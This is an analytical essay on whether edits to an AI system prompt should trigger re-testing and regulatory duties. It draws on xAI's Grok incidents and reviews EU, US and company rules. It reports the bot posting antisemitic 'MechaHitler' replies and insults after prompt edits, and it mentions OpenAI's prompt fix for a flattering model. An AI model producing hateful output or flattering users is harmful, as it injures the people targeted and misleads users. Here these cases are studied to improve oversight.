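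An alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. Before the market opened on August 1, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to the error, but the firm did not act on them. xAI's staff were also slow to switch off the bot in July. An automatic rule could restore the previous configuration as soon as an indicator crosses its limit, and staff could diagnose the problem afterward.

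A rollback works only if the developer restores everything that changed. Deleting the "politically incorrect" line on July 8, for instance, would not by itself have removed the instructions that xAI's code was adding. A rollback also does not affect posts that people have already read, copied or reported on, as the return of "MechaHitler" through search results showed.

### When a lighter test is enough

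Repeating every test after every edit may be impractical. xAI changed one prompt four times in ten days. Many edits only correct a typo or update a date, and these are probably harmless. Extensive testing would also delay urgent fixes. For example, a week of tests on OpenAI's prompt edit to reduce flattery, which Willison described as a temporary fix, would have prolonged the harm.

The objection is stronger for some tests than for others. At a million replies a day, the bot produces 1,500 in just over two minutes, so generating the replies for a broad sweep takes almost no time. A person who spends 20 seconds grading each reply needs more than eight hours, though an automatic grader can do most of this work. Expert attempts to break the system and careful review in many languages take far more effort, and a developer can't do them four times in ten days.

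False alarms add to the work of re-testing. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 1,500 test replies produce about 15 false alarms along with the three or so real insults. Somebody has to read them all, and a team that does this after every typo fix may stop taking the results seriously.

It is reasonable to divide the tests into tiers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a small, fixed set of tests that would suit the lowest tier. These tests run automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval system changes. They cover the most important tasks and all failures seen so far, and they check for broken rules, such as weaker refusals, instead of requiring identical text. Because the tests never change, they are poor at finding new kinds of failure.

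*CASPER* (2026) proposes saving time by grouping test cases by related subject and running the groups that matter most for a given change first. After a prompt edit, a developer should still reserve some test runs for random posts, because nobody knows in advance which subjects the edit will affect.

One possible scheme uses the sample sizes from the worked example:

| Tier | Changes | Tests |
|---|---|---|
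| Light | Exact return to a tested configuration; code changes that leave every saved input identical | Comparison of inputs; fixed test set |
| Standard | Other edits to the prompt or to code that assembles it | The light tests, 1,500 random posts with their threads, a set of hostile threads, and release to 1% of traffic |
| Full | Edits to persona, tone, refusals or the use of other people's posts; new models | The standard tests, about 7,800 replies under each prompt, expert attacks and review in several languages |

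The difficult part is deciding which tier an edit belongs in. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for reassessment after "major system changes", among other occasions. Most people would not consider a sentence about matching a post's tone major, yet xAI blamed such a sentence for the July replies. An edit's short length is therefore a poor reason to test it less, as is its author's belief that it concerns only one subject.

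A better reason to limit re-testing is that the edit cannot affect most replies. Suppose a developer wants a special rule for questions about South Africa and has the code insert it into the system prompt only when a post mentions the country. For all other posts, the model receives exactly the same text as before and has the same weights, so the probabilities of its replies do not change. The developer can reasonably limit most of the testing to posts that trigger the rule, plus a check that the code doesn't insert it elsewhere.

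A developer also has some basis for choosing a lighter tier, without the expert attacks, if replies under the old and new prompts are hard to tell apart on 1,500 random posts. A record of harmless edits is weaker evidence than it appears, because after 20 in a row, the true share of harmful edits could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The record also applies only to the model tested, so it should restart with each new model. In Neumann and colleagues' results, the same instruction barely affected GPT-4o mini but clearly affected GPT-4o.

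In an emergency, staff should be able to switch the bot off or restore a tested configuration without waiting for any test. New wording is riskier, even when it is meant to fix a problem. The light tests take only minutes, so a developer can run them before the new wording goes live and run the standard tests the next day.

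## Whether laws and company policies count a prompt edit as a change

A developer can skip all of these tests unless a law, a contract or its own policy requires them. Several governments reacted to Grok's July 2025 replies but mostly dealt with the offensive posts or with Grok as a product. Few looked at how xAI changes the bot's instructions.

### What officials and buyers did

A Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's content after authorities complained of insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values, according to Malay Mail (2025). Blocking content limits the damage from a bad edit but doesn't make another bad edit less likely.

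On July 9, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate "an alleged breach of the DSA", according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. The DSA, or Digital Services Act, is an EU law that requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

In September 2025, the Commission asked X for information about Grok, including the antisemitic posts, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. It opened a formal investigation on January 26, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By then its main concern was the sexualized images, though a spokesman also mentioned antisemitic content. Poland therefore got an investigation, but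 half a year later and largely for a different reason. On December 3, 2026, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* still treated the outcome as open.

The Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, but not because of Grok. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the case concerned matters such as X's blue checkmarks, and that the US government is backing X's attempt to have a court annul the decision.

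The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, had been preparing a deal with xAI. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a report in Wired that the plan fell through after Grok's antisemitic replies. About two months later, in September 2025, the GSA agreed to let agencies buy Grok 4 and a faster version for 42 cents until March 2027, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

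Before the GSA signed, its AI safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported problems and looked for their root cause. An official told FedScoop that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. The article does not mention which system prompt the team used or whether it reproduced any of the problems. If the team tested the models without the reply bot's instructions and threads, a good result would reveal little about the July incident. It could still inform agencies, because they were buying the models, not the X account.

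The GSA also bases its approval on the model. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that "we approve model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets". Such an approval would presumably remain valid after xAI edited a prompt, although the GSA said it was monitoring the models continuously.

GSA staff later had evidence that the configuration matters. According to a GSA analysis quoted in a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". When that report appeared, Grok was still not on USAi, the GSA's platform for trying out AI models.

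The Pentagon also had a contract with xAI. On September 10, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published a letter that questioned the contract and cited both the "white genocide" and "MechaHitler" replies.

### Platform law and AI law

Changing 20 words of a system prompt, as xAI did on July 8, may create a legal duty, depending on what each law treats as a change.

Under the DSA, X must send the European Commission a special risk assessment before deploying any Grok functions that have, in the Commission's words, "a critical impact on X's risk profile". The July incident shows that a few lines of text can have a serious impact, but it is not obvious that editing existing instructions counts as deploying a function. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* says the duty applies to "new features", which would cover the launch of the reply bot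 but probably not a later edit to its prompt. The Commission's decision could clarify this.

X also has to assess its risks every year, and an annual assessment could cover prompt edits after the fact. But Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports and found that none mentions Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Without an assessment of the bot from before an edit, regulators have nothing to compare the edited version with.

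The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Grok. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission explained when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the legal duties of its provider. The main test is whether

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

where C is the computing power used for training. A prompt edit uses none, so it can never meet this test, however much it changes the answers. When the original developer changes its own model, the guidelines generally treat the result as the same model at a later stage of its life.

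The AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice is more flexible. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as xAI has, prepare a report on each of their most advanced models. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their argument that the risks are acceptable. A change in how the model is used or integrated into other products can count, so a prompt edit could qualify. However, the chapter focuses on severe risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. An edit that removed a safeguard against questions about pathogens might therefore require an update, while one that made a bot insult Polish politicians probably would not.

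California's SB 53 has a similar focus. Developers of the largest models must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but its purpose is to prevent catastrophes, such as events that kill more than 50 people. A court would have to read the phrase very broadly to cover a 20-word prompt edit about political correctness. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law. According to a notice beside Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act in November 2026.

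### US procurement rules

Federal purchasing rules are more relevant because they deal with what a chatbot writes. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that lets agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies.

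Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, user guides and a way to report biased answers. System prompts are among the items an agency may request if it wants more assurance, so an agency can buy a chatbot without seeing its system prompt.

Vought writes in a footnote that agencies "should similarly consider requiring vendors to provide updated disclosures" when a vendor adds new AI enhancements, features or components. A vendor could argue that deleting a sentence from a prompt adds none of these. Even if an agency disagreed, it would only have to consider asking for new documents, and the footnote does not mention new tests. Agencies have begun to put the memo into practice. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, sent its purchasing staff a letter about it in May.

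A stricter draft clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give contractors seven days to report any change that "materially increases output bias or decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". It fits the Grok incidents better than the other rules discussed here because it would apply regardless of the edit's length or whether the contractor changed weights, code or text.

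Its weakness is that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, and a contractor that doesn't test its edits may never identify one. If the clause had applied to the reply bot in July, xAI would have met the deadline, since its staff noticed bad replies on July 8 and it published its explanation on July 11. The rule would not have shortened the 16 hours that the revived instructions were active. A contractor must also describe "the evaluation approach used", so the GSA evidently expects some testing, but the paragraph doesn't require any particular test.

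Another paragraph would let the government run its own automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". These tests would cover the system prompt, unlike an approval of a model family. They would also shift the work of finding harmful edits to the government, which may not know when an edit was made.

After contractors objected to the first draft, the GSA published a narrower version in June 2026. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the revision names system prompts as one way a contractor might introduce ideological bias. The seven-day notice now covers changes that "may" have harmful effects, so a contractor could owe a notice before it has proof of harm. The revision also calls for 30 days' notice of planned material changes, such as replacing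 a model.

The revised clause gives companies that configure a model through system prompts a separate role, "LLM System Integrator". However, Crowell & Moring point out that contractors would not have to disclose trade secrets. A vendor that regards its prompt as a trade secret might have to report that an edit increased bias without having to show the edit.

The clause is not yet binding. GSA (2026) asked for comments before it decided whether to proceed with a formal rule.

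### Companies' own frameworks

Large AI companies also publish frameworks that set out when they will assess a model for severe risks. At the time of the Grok incidents, these frameworks rarely covered prompt edits.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in effect in July 2025 called for a full assessment once a model had become notably more capable. The company defined this as a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. A twenty-word prompt edit would fall far short of either threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was broader because it also covered significant changes in how the company deployed a model, if they meant that an earlier safety report no longer reasonably applied. A prompt edit could count as such a change, but mainly for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

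xAI published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, a month after the antisemitic replies. It too deals mainly with malicious use and loss of control, and it sets numerical limits, for instance on how often the system answers restricted questions. An edit that weakened refusals could push Grok over such a limit. Praise of Hitler would not, because the limits measure something else.

Companies made their firmest commitments on prompt edits after something had gone wrong. In May 2025, xAI promised to review prompt edits but not to test them. Anthropic has promised to test every prompt edit, but only for Claude Code.

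| Rule | Does a 20-word edit count? | Duty if it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Probably not, unless it counts as a new function | Assess risks before deployment | In force; Grok case open |
| AI Act guidelines on modified models | No | Duties of a model provider | Published July 2025 |
| AI Act Code of Practice | Only if it undermines the case on severe risks | Update the model report | Voluntary; xAI signed the safety chapter |
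| California's SB 53 | Very unlikely | Publish a report | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Very unlikely | Similar to California's | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Vought's memo | If the agency's contract covers it | Update disclosures | In force; expires December 2027 unless renewed |
| GSA's revised clause | Yes, if it may materially worsen the output | Notify the buyer within seven days | Proposal; comments closed August 3, 2026 |

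### The case for showing users the prompt

Most of the duties in the table are to report something. A company could meet a duty to disclose a prompt edit while ignoring a duty to re-test after it, or the reverse. Disclosure lets outsiders see the new wording and look for trouble, but they may only find it after release. The developer can find harm before release by re-testing, though the public may never learn that anything changed.

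The best evidence on disclosure is *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a 2026 survey by Neumann, Pi and Singh. Neumann also led the *Position is Power* study. The researchers explained system prompts to 109 people, showed them real examples, and asked what they would want to know and when.

| Preference | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Some transparency about system prompts | 89% |
| Information at first use | 60% |
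| Information when the system is updated | 55% |
| Information available in the settings | 55% |
| The full prompt | 27% |
| A summary | 23% |
| Some control over the prompt | 79% |
| Freedom to edit it without restriction | 8% |

Of the participants, 73% accepted security as a valid concern about publishing prompts, and 57% accepted misuse as one.

The sample is small, but it shows clear demand for some transparency, because the margin of error around 89% is only about six percentage points. The margin is about nine points for the 55% who wanted information at updates, so the true share could be slightly below half. The 55% figure matters most here because a user who read the prompt only at first use would not have learned about any of xAI's July edits.

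The sample also limits how widely the survey's findings apply. About 44% of participants used AI every day, and only 12% had been fully unaware that system prompts exist. People who rarely use chatbots may care less. Stating a preference also takes no effort, so someone who asks for notices in a survey might ignore them in practice.

Even researchers who specialize in system prompts can lose track of what changed. Neumann and colleagues attribute the July replies to "unauthorized changes", the explanation xAI gave for the May incident. The mistake doesn't affect their survey results, but it suggests that a clear public log of edits would help experts as well as users.

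### Should a prompt edit count?

The main argument for exempting prompt edits is that they are so frequent. Under the first GSA draft, contractors would have to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 15 days to evaluate a minor new version of a model. If the reply bot's four published edits in July 2025 had required consecutive 15-day periods, xAI would have needed 60 days for changes it made in ten. The wait would also have delayed urgent fixes.

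Paperwork is also a burden, particularly for firms that build on someone else's model. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed parts of the revised GSA clause but asked for lighter compliance duties and a phased schedule. Pullin and colleagues note that a contractor may be responsible for an AI provider that doesn't know it is supporting a federal contract. That contractor could hardly report the provider's prompt edits within seven days.

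Companies also have reasons to keep the text private. Neumann and colleagues list several, including protecting proprietary methods and keeping users from studying the guardrails to get around them. These are good reasons not to publish every prompt in full, but a company can still test an edit in private.

A threshold based on computing power is at least easy to apply, because a developer knows in advance how much training it plans to do and a regulator can check. Nobody can predict how much a sentence in a prompt will change a model's answers, so a rule based on effects leaves companies less certain about what the law requires.

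A rule based on training compute is easy to apply, but it may miss changes that matter to users, because companies also set policies in prompts. According to Neumann and colleagues, Anthropic changed Claude's prompt within months from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content of that kind. On July 15, 2025, xAI deleted a passage that told Grok it was "okay with vulgarity". Neither change shows up in a measure of training compute. A law that covers retraining but not prompts also gives developers a reason to make changes in the prompt if they want to avoid scrutiny.

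For government buyers, there is also an argument from existing law. According to a commentary published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, "procurement decisions must account for material changes in risk". The commentary is about Grok's sexualized images, but the principle applies however the risk changed. An agency that approved a chatbot based on its test results has the same reason to review that approval whether new weights or new instructions made the results obsolete.

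The number of edits is a reason to treat them differently from new models, but not to exempt them all. Developers already save each version of a prompt, so keeping a dated log for regulators or buyers would take little extra work, and a company could withhold sensitive wording from the public version. Formal notices could then be limited to edits that materially change behavior, as the GSA proposes. The rule would also have to require a basic comparison of outputs before release, because otherwise the developers that test least would report the fewest changes.
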